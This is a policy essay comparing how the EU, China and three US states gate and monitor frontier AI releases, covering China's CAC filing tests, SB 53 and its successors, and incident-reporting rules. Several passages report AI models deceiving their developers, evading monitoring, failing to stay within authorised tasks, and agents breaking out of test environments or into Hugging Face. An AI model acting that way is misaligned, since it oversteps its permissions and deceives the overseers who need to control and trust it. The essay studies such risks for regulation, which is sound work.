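Defenders of self-assessment usually argue that companies know their systems best, that there are too few qualified outside assessors, and that fines discourage lying. This is fairly persuasive for ordinary high-risk software, because authorities can demand the documents and withdraw a faulty product, and much of the harm from a bad ranking system builds up slowly enough for them to act. It is less persuasive for a model that might help someone carry out a major cyberattack, because a fine or recall would come too late. The AI Office should therefore test the most capable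 models itself before release, or choose the outside evaluators who do.

It may not have the staff to do so. Stan (2026) reports in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* that the unit that evaluates models had 36 people when enforcement began. Member states were also behind. 高 reports that by March 2026 only eight of the 27 had told the Commission which authority would be their single point of contact, although the deadline was August 2025.

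Even if the rules are good, enforcing them late leaves people with less protection in the meantime. Under the original timetable, a provider of hiring software would have needed an assessment from August 2026. Now applicants must wait until December 2027 for that safeguard, and longer if the employer uses an older version that the Act exempts. EU discrimination and data protection law already apply, but they mostly help people who suspect that something has gone wrong, and a rejected applicant seldom knows how the software ranked anyone else.

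The Commission sent its first requests within three weeks of gaining its powers over models, and the Omnibus requires the EU to give the AI Office adequate resources. The office can also recover the cost of investigating AI systems that break the rules. These steps are useful, but money recovered after a violation does not pay for experts to look for the next one. The EU should fund the evaluation unit in advance and hire enough people to check the reports that developers already have to send.

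## China's registration of generative AI services before public release

In China, a company generally cannot offer a chatbot or image generator to the public until the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, has accepted a filing and given the service a number. Officials test the model first and can delay its release until they are satisfied. The EU, by contrast, lets developers release a general-purpose model without official permission.

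### The algorithm filing and the generative AI filing

Chinese rules require filings from services with "public opinion properties" or the "capacity for social mobilization", but do not define either phrase. In practice, the rules cover all AI services open to the public, according to *Understanding the Role of Algorithm Registers in AI Governance* (Pi, Li and Singh, 2026).

The algorithm filing began in March 2022 with recommendation algorithms, such as those that choose the next video in an app. Regulators later extended it to synthetic media and generative AI. Companies enter details of their business, algorithm and product in an online system and attach an assessment of the algorithm's security. The 2022 rules let companies file up to ten working days after launch, so the filing started as a notification. By November 2025 the register held 5,822 algorithms from 3,787 organisations.

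The generative AI filing is much more demanding and examines the model itself. Its legal basis is weak because the Interim Measures on generative AI, in force since August 2023, mention only a security assessment and the existing algorithm filing. Officials developed the tougher procedure in practice, and Pi and colleagues note that its offline consultations have no explicit basis in law. Companies usually complete the algorithm filing first, then the generative AI filing if the product is open to the public.

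### From application to public list

*SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, a pseudonymous article by Bit Wise based on interviews with Chinese lawyers in 2024, gives the most detailed account of the procedure. The company applies to the CAC office in its province and submits a security self-assessment, its user agreement, the rules its staff follow when labelling training data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions.

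The company also creates accounts that let officials test the model before its public release. If officials dislike the answers, the company retrains the model and they test it again, sometimes over several rounds. Some lawyers said the CAC had passed this testing to outside agencies, though they did not say which.

The provincial office forwards the application to the national CAC for final approval, according to Briefly's *Thousands of Companies Are Driving China's AI Boom*. Lawyers disagreed about whether provincial offices run their own tests, and practice may vary. After approval, the CAC adds the service to a public list, which gives basic facts such as the company, product and filing number but not the test results.

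Scholars have disagreed about whether this process is simple registration or closer to licensing. Angela Huyue Zhang, a legal scholar, wrote that many companies merely had to register their security assessments. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, an American think tank, wrote that regulators treated registration more like licensing, because they withheld acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. The lawyers' accounts support Sheehan, and a registration process that makes a company wait for official approval is in effect an approval gate.

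### The tests and their pass marks

Companies test their models against a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect on 1 November 2025. It replaced a February 2024 technical document, which CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, translated as *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024). The standard is formally a recommendation, but *Boiling the Frog* (2026), a paper on the safety of AI agents, treats it as a requirement for filing.

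The standard, in CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2026), lists 31 risks. Eight are violations of "socialist core values", including subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography and harmful false information. Nine are kinds of discrimination, five are commercial violations such as copyright infringement, and seven concern other people's rights, such as privacy. The last two, inaccurate and unhelpful answers, matter mainly for sensitive services such as medical information.

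Testing starts with the training data. A company must sample each source before collecting from it, and again afterwards. If more than 5% of a source's content is "illegal and unhealthy", the company may not use that source.

The company also writes its own test. Its main question bank must have at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 risks, and the company must update it monthly. The company needs another 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The questions it should answer must cover China's political system, history and "heroic martyrs", among other subjects, so a company cannot pass by making its model refuse every political question.

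The table gives the main tests with results for an invented chatbot trained on text:

| Test | Minimum sample | Pass mark | Invented chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data, checked by people | 4,000 items | 96% acceptable | 97% |
| Training data, checked by software | 10% of the data | 98% acceptable | 98.6% |
| Answers, checked by people | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable | 93% |
| Answers, checked by software | 1,000 questions | 90% acceptable | 91.5% |
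| Questions it should refuse | 300 questions | At least 95% refused | 288 refused (96%) |
| Questions it should answer | 300 questions | At most 5% refused | 21 refused (7%) |

The chatbot fails because it refused 21 harmless questions, over the limit of 15, and a model must pass every test. Suppose the company retrains it to be less cautious. It now refuses only 12 harmless questions, but it also refuses only 282 of the questions it should refuse, three short of the minimum, so it fails again. The company has to teach the model to tell the two kinds of question apart.

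The 90% pass mark applies to the model's own output, before any filter removes bad answers. This is a good feature, because a model that depends entirely on a keyword filter is unsafe once someone gets around it.

A chatbot can get a high overall score despite a serious weakness. The question bank needs only 50 questions on each political or discrimination risk and 20 on each of the others. If 50 of the 2,000 questions concern terrorism, about 25 will appear in a random sample of 1,000. A chatbot could give an unacceptable answer to all 25 and still score 97.5%. The standard should set a separate pass mark for each serious risk.

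Officials can look for such weaknesses through their own test accounts. Nobody outside the process knows what they ask.

### How many services have passed

The latest official count appears in the Cyberspace Administration of China's *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). By 31 October 2026, 1,245 generative AI services had completed the filing. Another 955 applications had completed a lighter registration for products that call a model already on the list. Cui (2025) and MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) give earlier totals:

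| Date | Services filed | Applications registered |
|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 64 | – |
| December 2024 | 302 | – |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

The CAC does not appear to publish how long applications take. Tech Jacks Solutions, a consultancy, estimates three to six months for the generative AI filing. AppInChina, another consultancy, puts the algorithm filing at up to 40 working days (*What is China's AI Algorithm Filing?*).

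Refusals are harder to count, because the government lists only successful filings. If the CAC kept sending an application back until the company gave up, there would be no public record of it. One of the lawyers Bit Wise interviewed said that a company cannot really fail, since it can always adjust the model and try again. In May 2024 the Chinese news outlet 36kr estimated that only about 45% of 305 Chinese models had completed the filing, but 60 of the 305 came from academic institutions, which may never have planned to offer them to the public.

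More is known about enforcement after launch. Some app stores have removed noncompliant apps and now ask for an algorithm number before listing new ones. Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026* (2026) warns that the CAC may take down unfiled services in enforcement sweeps, especially those that have many users or generate illegal content. It also reports that prosecutors have charged the founder of Alien Chat, an AI service, over pornographic content the AI generated.

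### Updates, borrowed models and open weights

When a company changes information in its filing, it must report the change within ten working days. The national standard also calls for companies to repeat their own safety assessment after an "important" update and keep the results. It does not define "important", so each company judges whether its own update qualifies, as with hiring software in the EU.

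Formal changes to filings seem to be rare. The CAC announced only one in September and October 2026, when its list had more than a thousand services. Companies must have updated far more than one model in those two months, so most updates apparently do not lead to a published change. Extending a service to new devices can lead to one. Apple completed a filing to bring its Apple Intelligence features to tablets and laptops, according to a November headline in Yicai's *国家网信办：9月至10月新增133款生成式人工智能服务在国家网信办完成备案* (2026).

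A company that builds another firm's filed model into its product through a programming interface needs only the lighter registration, which the local CAC office handles. The company must show users the model's name and filing number. The lighter registration saves officials from testing the same model hundreds of times, but the new product may give the model tools and data that the original tests never covered.

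A company must complete the full generative AI filing procedure itself if it fine-tunes a model's parameters or runs an open-weight model itself, according to AppInChina's *What is China's AIGC Filing?*. This is much stricter than the EU's one-third threshold for fine-tuning. A Chinese company that cheaply strips out a model's safeguards would have to put the modified model through the tests before offering it to the public.

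The filing requirement applies to services offered to the public in mainland China. A bank that runs a model only for its own staff would generally not need to file, though Bit Wise reported hearing that officials had sometimes applied the requirement to products meant only for business customers. The requirement also gives China no control over what people abroad do with Chinese open-weight models they have downloaded.

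When a model runs on a phone, the company cannot monitor every conversation through its servers. The standard requires the phone to check generated content against a keyword library, keep safety logs and download security updates when it is online. Three of the services filed in September and October run on phones.

The requirements for releasing AI agents may depend on how risky their work is. *Boiling the Frog* describes a government policy under which agents for entertainment and office work would be regulated mostly through self-assessment and reporting. It also describes a planned mandatory standard for agent security.

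### Reporting within hours

China's shortest reporting deadlines come from its general cybersecurity rules, which took effect on 1 November 2025. They apply to anyone who owns or runs a network or provides services through one, and so to AI companies. CBL Translations' *National Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Administrative Procedures* gives these limits, which run from when the operator learns of the incident:

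| Operator | First report goes to | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Any operator, if the incident affects critical infrastructure systems | Cybersecurity agency and police | 1 hour |
| Bodies under central government agencies | Their own cyberspace affairs office | 2 hours |
| Others, including most AI companies | Provincial CAC office | 4 hours |

Operators must report only larger incidents, such as a leak of personal information about more than a million citizens, according to Morgan Lewis' *China Issues New Cybersecurity Incident Reporting Framework* (2025). An operator that does not yet know the cause can send the basic facts first and add the rest within 24 hours. It must send a full analysis within 30 days of resolving the incident.

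The four-hour reporting deadline is much shorter than the EU's limits of 2 to 15 days. The Chinese rules also require officials to act quickly, giving a provincial office one hour to tell the national CAC. NHTSA, by contrast, often took days to follow up reports that it used to require within one day. The Chinese rules allow lighter penalties, or none, for operators that took proper precautions and reported as required. That gives companies a reason to report incidents, which California's rules on open recalls may not.

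The rules define an incident as harm to networks, information systems or data that also affects the country, society or the economy. A company would have four hours to report the theft of a chatbot's records on two million users. The rules would probably not apply if the chatbot gave two million users dangerous medical advice, because every system would be working as designed. The definition also excludes near misses.

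Article 14 of the Interim Measures, translated in AGORA's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, requires a provider that discovers illegal content to stop generating it, correct the model and report to the authorities. It sets no specific deadline. China also has guidelines on emergency response for generative AI, which were updated in September 2025 according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). But it seems to have no general duty, like the one in Article 73 of the EU AI Act, to report injuries caused by AI.

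### Companion services

Rules in force since 15 July 2026 cover AI services that imitate a human personality and offer continuing emotional interaction, such as a virtual friend. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) explains that they exclude customer service, work assistants and educational tools. The provider must carry out a safety assessment and send the report to the provincial CAC office at several points:

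- before launching the service or adding companion features to an existing one
- when new technology changes the service significantly
- when it reaches 1 million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users
- when it poses risks to national security or the public interest

Provincial offices can also order an assessment at any time (City-Yuwa, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法*, 2026). The assessment must cover how the service recognises users in crisis, how long people use it, how old they are, and how the company handles complaints.

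The user threshold is a good idea that other countries could copy. A companion app may be harmless with a thousand adult users but cause real trouble with a million, many of them lonely or young, even if the model hasn't changed. Rules that require reassessment only after a modification would miss this.

A provider that finds a major safety risk must act, for instance by restricting functions or suspending the service, and keep records. If a user's life seems to be in danger, the provider must intervene and notify a guardian or emergency contact. SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, says that providers must also report incidents to the authorities, but the law firm Latham & Watkins lists no such duty.

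The maximum fine under the new rules is 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), even when a violation harms someone's life or health. A fine that size would have little effect on a large company. Losing its place in the app stores would do more damage, and the stores must check that a companion service has completed its assessment and filing before they list it.

### Political content and other dangers

Strong evidence indicates that the registration requirement mainly controls what AI systems say, especially about politics. The legal trigger for registration is influence on public opinion. Everyone Bit Wise interviewed agreed that content would be the officials' main concern. The standard calls for at least 200 blocked keywords for each "core values" risk and at least 100 for each kind of discrimination, but none for the other 14 risks. The questions that a model must refuse also need to cover only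 those two groups of risks.

None of the 31 risks specifically covers help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, or a model escaping human control. Developers must consider all three under the EU's code of practice. Chinese officials could perhaps treat instructions for a weapon as a threat to national security or as content that other laws prohibit. But a company could build a question bank that meets every numerical requirement in the standard without including a question about how to make a pathogen.

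The standard goes beyond political control to cover privacy, copyright and discrimination, and it requires companies to check their models for backdoors (hidden triggers that make a model misbehave).

Some researchers think the procedure could later serve other purposes. The Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the algorithm registry "regulatory scaffolding" because officials can reuse it for each new regulation and gain experience each time. It has worked that way so far. The registry for recommendation algorithms grew to include chatbots, and the rules on AI companions built on both. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* argues that assessment before release and monitoring afterwards could be extended to more severe threats.

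The CAC has access to models before release and the power to delay them, which are what a regulator would need most to test for dangerous capabilities. It is much less clear whether it has the skill. Officials can test for offensive statements by asking a list of questions and reading the answers, but they would need biologists and long experiments to test whether a model could help make a pathogen. Pi and colleagues could not observe how officials verify what companies submit, and a lawyer told Bit Wise in 2024 that the CAC was struggling with the number of filings. The CAC has since become busier, accepting 133 services in September and October 2026, or about three every working day.

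### Which companies gain or lose

A wait of three to six months is a disadvantage in a field where a model can be out of date within a year. It most affects products for the public. Bit Wise suggests that some companies may sell to businesses instead, or launch abroad while they wait. Foreign-invested companies can struggle to get their algorithm filings approved, according to AppInChina. Large Chinese companies have had a say in the rules, since Baidu, Alibaba Cloud, Huawei Cloud and DeepSeek helped draft the standard.

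However, the registration requirement has not kept small companies out. In the algorithm register, 76% of organisations had filed only one algorithm, while Tencent, the most active, had filed 33. Some local governments pay companies to take part, and Shenzhen has offered up to 1 million yuan for each registered algorithm. The number of generative AI services on the CAC's list has also roughly quadrupled since the end of 2024.

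The filing requirement probably delays companies more than it keeps them out of the market. Nobody outside the CAC can test whether it treats some companies better than others without knowing how many applications it received, how long each one waited and how many companies gave up. The CAC should publish those figures. They would reveal nothing about how to evade the tests, and they would help companies plan their launches with less guesswork.

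## California, New York and Illinois: published safety frameworks and incident reports

In China, officials test a chatbot before the public may use it. In three US states, the developer decides whether to release a chatbot but must publish the rules it will follow, and the attorney general can seek fines if the developer breaks them. California's law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), took effect in January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act copy most of its wording and start to apply in January 2027.

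Before SB 53, California's legislature passed a stricter bill, SB 1047. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in 2024 and signed SB 53 on 29 September 2025, according to the law firm Goodwin (2025). *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of state bills up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that the toughest bills had failed, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice had become law.

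### Which models and companies the laws cover

All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Later training by the same developer counts towards the total, so a company can't stay below the threshold by splitting training into stages.

Most duties fall on large developers, defined as those that, with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A smaller company that trains a frontier model must publish basic facts about it and report incidents, but does not have to write a safety framework. The main fines also apply only to large developers. A start-up below that threshold that trained a frontier model with investors' money and then hid a deadly accident would break these laws without risking a fine under them.

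Companies that fine-tune somebody else's model generally fall outside the laws, because a frontier developer must itself have used, or plan to use, more than 10²⁶ operations. As in the EU, this excludes companies that remove a model's safeguards using little compute.

The duties concern "catastrophic risk", which the laws define as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of three things:

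- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or a crime such as murder or theft, without meaningful human supervision
- evade the control of its developer or user

A chatbot that harmed its users one at a time would therefore not count, however many it harmed.

### When each duty starts

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment to it on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amendment, New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, replaced the act's original text with language close to California's law. Illinois's governor signed that state's law on 6 July 2026.

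| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Reports on new models | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 or 2028 |
| Safety framework | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |
| Disclosure statement | None | January 2027 | January 2027 |
| Annual outside audit | None | None | January 2028 |
| Maximum fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | Same as New York |

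Illinois's law is loosely drafted, so it is unclear when reports on new models become mandatory. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Latham & Watkins, and the text of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* delays only the framework and the audit until 2028. But the law firm McDermott, in *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*, reads the reports as starting in 2028 too. That would make practical sense, because a large developer's report must summarise tests done under its framework, which Illinois will not require before then.

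The disclosure statement is the only one of these documents that a company must file with a state agency before it may operate. From 2027, no large developer may develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York or Illinois without filing one and paying its share of the regulator's costs. The statement lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, but contains no safety information. A company that fails to file can be charged $1,000 a day.

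### How a company's own framework becomes the gate

Leading developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily. SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with" and publish one (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025).

The framework must cover ten subjects, including how the developer decides that a model's abilities could pose a catastrophic risk, which safeguards it then applies, how it uses outside evaluators, how it protects unreleased models from theft, and how it reviews all this before deciding to release a model or use it widely inside the company. The law lets the developer set the thresholds. Legislative staff analyzing an earlier draft for the California State Assembly likewise wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for these plans.

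The words "comply with" make the framework a deployment gate. Suppose three companies build equally dangerous models, and each company's safeguards block 97% of test requests for help with a pathogen. Company A's framework forbids release below 99%, and company B's forbids it below 95%. Company C's only requires senior staff to weigh the results. The law stops A from releasing its model, lets B release an equally dangerous one, and probably leaves the decision to C's senior staff.

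So the company with the most careful framework takes the greatest legal risk, and a lawyer might well advise it to write a vaguer one. New York partly addresses this by requiring developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject, while California and Illinois require them to describe only how they "approach" it. The New York State Senate's *S. 10456* (2026), a bill from May, would go further by having the state set minimum standards for frameworks.

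A company can also weaken its own requirements. It must publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, but it has 30 days to do so. Company A could apparently cut its requirement to 95%, release the model the same afternoon, and publish the change and its justification a month later. The FDA, by contrast, reviews a device maker's acceptance criteria in advance. The states should at least require a company to publish a weaker rule before using it.

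Even so, the duty improves on voluntary promises. Before SB 53, a developer that ignored its framework risked embarrassment, but now the attorney general can sue it. The attorney general can also sue over materially false or misleading statements about compliance, unless the developer made them reasonably and in good faith. California and Illinois also protect employees responsible for managing these risks if they report a violation.

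### Did the law require OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra?

A developer sometimes stops its own release. OpenAI dropped its plan to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026). OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of company standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as people intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and had trouble staying within authorised tasks.

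SB 53, the only one of the three laws then in force, would have barred the release only if it violated OpenAI's published framework. If the standards Jain mentioned were separate internal ones, SB 53 did not prevent OpenAI from releasing the model. New York's and Illinois's laws would have led to the same result because they use the same mechanism.

Even if the release had broken the framework, California could not have blocked it under SB 53. The attorney general could have sued afterwards for up to $1 million per violation. The maximum penalty for one violation is at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company that counts as large under the law.

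OpenAI's decision to cancel the release did not by itself create a legal duty to tell anyone about the failed tests. A developer must publish a report only when it makes a model available to others. The state might have learned something from the confidential summaries that large developers send about models they use internally, but only if OpenAI had assessed the catastrophic risk from using the model internally.

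OpenAI's decision shows that a company can enforce its own deployment gate even when a release is only weeks away. But it is weak evidence of what a company under more financial pressure would do, and a competitor with lower standards could have lawfully released the same model.

### The four kinds of critical safety incident

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident", which means one of four events:

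| Event | Must someone be injured or killed? |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a model's parameters, or their alteration or theft | Yes |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | No, large property damage can be enough |
| Loss of control of a model | Yes |
| A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring | No, but it must show a materially increased catastrophic risk |

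The first category leaves out most thefts. If a foreign government copied a frontier model, the developer would not have to report it until the theft resulted in an injury or death. By then the model might have been in use abroad for months, and the developer might never learn that the theft had led to the harm. The EU's code of practice requires developers to report serious thefts whether or not anyone is hurt.

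The second depends on the definition of catastrophic risk. The natural reading is that the harm must reach 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, though a cautious lawyer might advise reporting a smaller disaster of the same kind. Under that reading, a cyberattack by an unsupervised agent that cost hospitals $900 million and injured nobody would fall below the threshold. A fall in share prices does not count as damage.

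The third usually wouldn't cover an AI agent that escapes from its test environment, because such an agent tends to damage computers and data rather than injure people. This gap became a practical issue in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

Only the fourth category covers near misses. The model's deception must be aimed at its developer, not at a user or another company's security system, and must happen outside a test designed to provoke it. Excluding such tests spares developers from reporting every successful experiment, but it also lets them withhold results that a regulator would want to see. If a company's tests showed that each new model deceived its developers more often than the last, the company would not have to report any of those results.

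New York and Illinois use the same four categories in almost identical words. The 2025 version of New York's bill, published by the New York State Senate, had a broader definition that would have included more near misses. It covered certain incidents that gave "demonstrable evidence of an increased risk of critical harm". The final act also dropped outside audits and whistleblower protections and lowered the fines, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations*.

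### How fast a developer must report

In California, a developer must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

SB 53's emergency deadline applies only to events that already count as critical safety incidents, which makes it less useful than it looks. Suppose a developer learns that thieves have copied its model and are using it to plan an attack. The theft does not qualify until someone is hurt, so SB 53 does not require the developer to warn the police before then. The law should not depend on companies choosing to give that warning, even though a responsible one surely would.

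New York and Illinois keep the 24-hour rule and shorten the ordinary deadline to 72 hours. In Illinois, the 72 hours begin when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. New York lists both that starting point and the moment the developer determines that an incident has occurred, but does not specify which prevails.

When a reporting period starts can matter more than how many days it lasts. Suppose a developer sees strong signs of an incident on 1 March and finishes investigating on 20 March. In Illinois, its report is due on 4 March. New York's could be due on 4 March or 23 March, depending on how officials read the word "or". California's would be due on 16 March if the developer "discovered" the incident when it saw the strong signs, or on 4 April if it did so only when it finished investigating. A company should not get a later deadline because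 its investigation is slow, so California and New York should adopt Illinois's wording.

The reports can be short. They give the date, the reasons the event qualifies and a brief description, and the reporting forms must also include a question about whether the incident involved internal use. The laws do not require the developer to state how many people were using the model. The developer may send further information later but does not have to, whereas the EU's code requires a final report. New York could require more without a new law, because the act lets its new office in the Department of Financial Services consider additional reporting requirements, including information after an incident.

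### New versions and models used inside the company

Frontier developers must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new or substantially modified frontier model. Every report must include basic facts such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results and the role of outside evaluators. They may leave out trade secrets and security-sensitive details, but they must describe the kind of information they removed and keep the full version for five years.

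Nobody has to read the report before the release. The laws also let the developer decide what "substantially modified" means, since the framework must explain how the developer makes that judgement. One company might publish a new report when it gives a model access to a user's bank account, while another might treat that as a routine update. California's DMV handles this better for driverless cars, because its rules list the changes that need permission. The AI laws also don't require a new report when users discover a dangerous ability in an existing model.

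The three laws are stronger than a release gate on models that never reach the public, because a release gate doesn't apply to those models. In *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation*, Narayan (2026) points out that developers often run more advanced models internally than they release, sometimes with fewer safeguards.

The states require a large developer to explain in its framework how it manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. The developer must also send officials a summary of any assessment of that risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. Developers must report critical safety incidents whether or not the model has been released.

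However, the phrase "any assessment" lets the developer decide how much to assess, and officials receive only a summary. In California, the developer can set an alternative schedule for submitting them, while in New York the state's office must agree to one. All three states keep the summaries confidential. This is reasonable because the summaries may describe weaknesses that a thief could exploit, but it means that only a few officials can notice an important omission.

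### What Illinois's audits add

From 2028, every large developer covered by the Illinois act must hire an outside auditor each year. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) calls this a significant step beyond the other states' laws.

The auditor must have experience with people who understand frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee cannot depend on the findings. The auditor can see unredacted documents. Its report must state whether the developer substantially complied, describe any important deviations, and assess the developer's internal controls. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy.

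An audit could catch a company that publishes a strict framework and ignores it, which outsiders would be unlikely to discover. But a company with a weak framework, such as Company B with its 95% requirement, would pass an honest audit, because the auditor checks whether the developer followed its own rules and doesn't have to judge whether they were good enough.

The audit is also limited to the part of the act that deals with frameworks, transparency reports, internal-use summaries and truthful statements. Incident reporting is in another part, so the auditor does not have to check whether the company reported every incident it should have. The auditor would still examine how the company follows its procedures for identifying incidents, since the framework has to include them. Illinois should extend the audit to the incident reports, because a company has a motive to decide that an embarrassing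 event does not have to be reported.

Limits on access could also hinder audits. The developer may restrict note-taking and copying and require auditors to work on its premises. Some of these limits are necessary to protect secrets, but an auditor who cannot take notes will struggle to compare thousands of test results with what the company published.

New York may follow Illinois. *S. 10373* (2026), introduced in the New York State Senate in May, would have outside verifiers check developers' compliance with the state's requirements.

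### California's first year

The first official figures on incident reports under SB 53 are due in January 2027, when California's Office of Emergency Services must begin publishing an annual summary without company names. New York's first summary is due in 2028 and Illinois's in 2029. All three states exempt individual reports from public records laws, so the public cannot look for patterns in the meantime.

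California's first incident count will be hard to interpret, especially if it is small. A count of zero could mean that nothing serious happened, that developers failed to report, or that serious events fell outside the definition. The office could make the summary much more useful by stating how many reports did not qualify and why.

Fines would be more visible than reports, because the attorney general has to bring a civil action to collect them. But California has less leverage over AI models than over driverless cars, because SB 53 gives officials no power to suspend a model.

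### The governor's order of September 2026

By September 2026, Newsom had concluded that SB 53 was not enough, and that month he signed two more laws. SB 813 sets up certification for independent verification organisations, which are private bodies that can assess models for safety. AB 1405 creates a state register of AI auditors, with standards for their independence. The laws should produce a supply of qualified assessors, but they do not appear to require developers to hire one.

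On 18 September, Newsom issued an order meant to fill that gap. *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) refers to apparent attempts to make biological weapons with AI products and to AI agents defeating companies' security measures. The order gave officials until 16 November to recommend how California could require outside evaluation of models, independent verification of safety frameworks and an emergency "kill switch" (Kuang, *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies*, 2026). They also had to suggest how to make developers report "a range of loss-of-control incidents", which SB 53 mostly leaves out.

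Newsom appointed four experts from outside government as advisers. One idea under consideration was to place independent verifiers inside AI companies, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom announces world-leading experts to deliver on his AI executive order* (2026). This could solve the problem of annual auditors arriving months after a risky release.

The recommendations came out on 18 November. Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists the main ones:

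- The state sets baseline safety standards for all AI companies.
- Independent bodies test and verify models during training, development and deployment.
- Developers report a wider range of incidents and have verified plans for containing a dangerous model.
- The state can order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
- The state can cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

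These proposals would replace much of SB 53's approach. Companies A, B and C would have to meet the same minimum standard, and someone outside each company would check the result. But the proposals are still recommendations, and Newsom leaves office in January. His successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to move quickly on legislation, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

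The shutdown power would need faster reporting to be useful, because officials can hardly order an immediate shutdown if they hear about the emergency 15 days later. It also would not work on downloaded copies of open-weight models.

### Should evidence come before detailed rules?

The best defence of SB 53 is that lawmakers did not know enough to write better rules. In *Trust but Verify*, a report for the Carnegie Endowment, Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma". If governments act too early, they may lock in rules that do not work, but if they wait, people may suffer serious harm. SB 53 lets companies design their own safety practices, because they have most of the expertise, and requires them to disclose evidence that government can check and use to write later rules. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* first outlined this approach, and Brookings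 describes the law in similar terms.

Published safety frameworks have several advantages over a detailed government standard. Companies can update them as fast as the technology changes, whereas a standard written in 2024 might have required developers to test chatbots thoroughly for dangerous answers but omitted agents that break out of test environments. Researchers can also compare companies' methods, and a government that later sets a standard can start with the best of them.

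But the argument depends on the law producing good evidence, and SB 53's definition of an incident excludes much of it. A developer does not have to report a theft that has hurt nobody so far, or an escape that damages only computers. A state could learn from these events before a catastrophe happens. A law meant to collect evidence for later rules should have a low threshold for reporting, even if its threshold for punishment is high.

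Officials also have little ability to verify what companies tell them. They receive summaries that the companies wrote, and SB 53 gives them no right to inspect a model or repeat a test, so they rely heavily on employees to speak up. The law depends mostly on trusting companies until California requires the outside checks that its new laws have prepared for.

Singer and colleagues largely accept that more is needed. They say that California will have to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure that enough information on serious incidents reaches the government. They identify three early choices that will shape the results: which companies the law covers, how detailed frameworks must be, and how officials sort urgent incident reports from minor ones. (Several people who worked on the report have since moved to Anthropic, OpenAI or the California office that receives the reports,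 so they know the subject well but are not all neutral.)

By 1 January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the definitions of a frontier model and its developers. It must consider whether a company can tell before training that the law will apply, and whether outsiders can verify the answer. A simple computation threshold is easy for a company to apply in advance but hard for outsiders to verify. The department can only advise, so the legislature would have to make any change.

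On the second choice, the state should require frameworks to contain specific thresholds that an outsider could test, even before it sets its own. Companies could still try different methods, but they would no longer gain an advantage by being vague.

### Are three state laws too many?

Companies often object that each state will write different rules. Levi and colleagues describe an "emerging patchwork", while *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), by another law firm, Davis Wright Tremaine, describes a common model forming across the states. The second description is more accurate for now, because the definitions and most of the framework requirements match. One framework could probably satisfy all three states. The different deadlines are easy to manage, because a company that reports every incident within 72 hours of first reasonably believing it occurred will meet all three.

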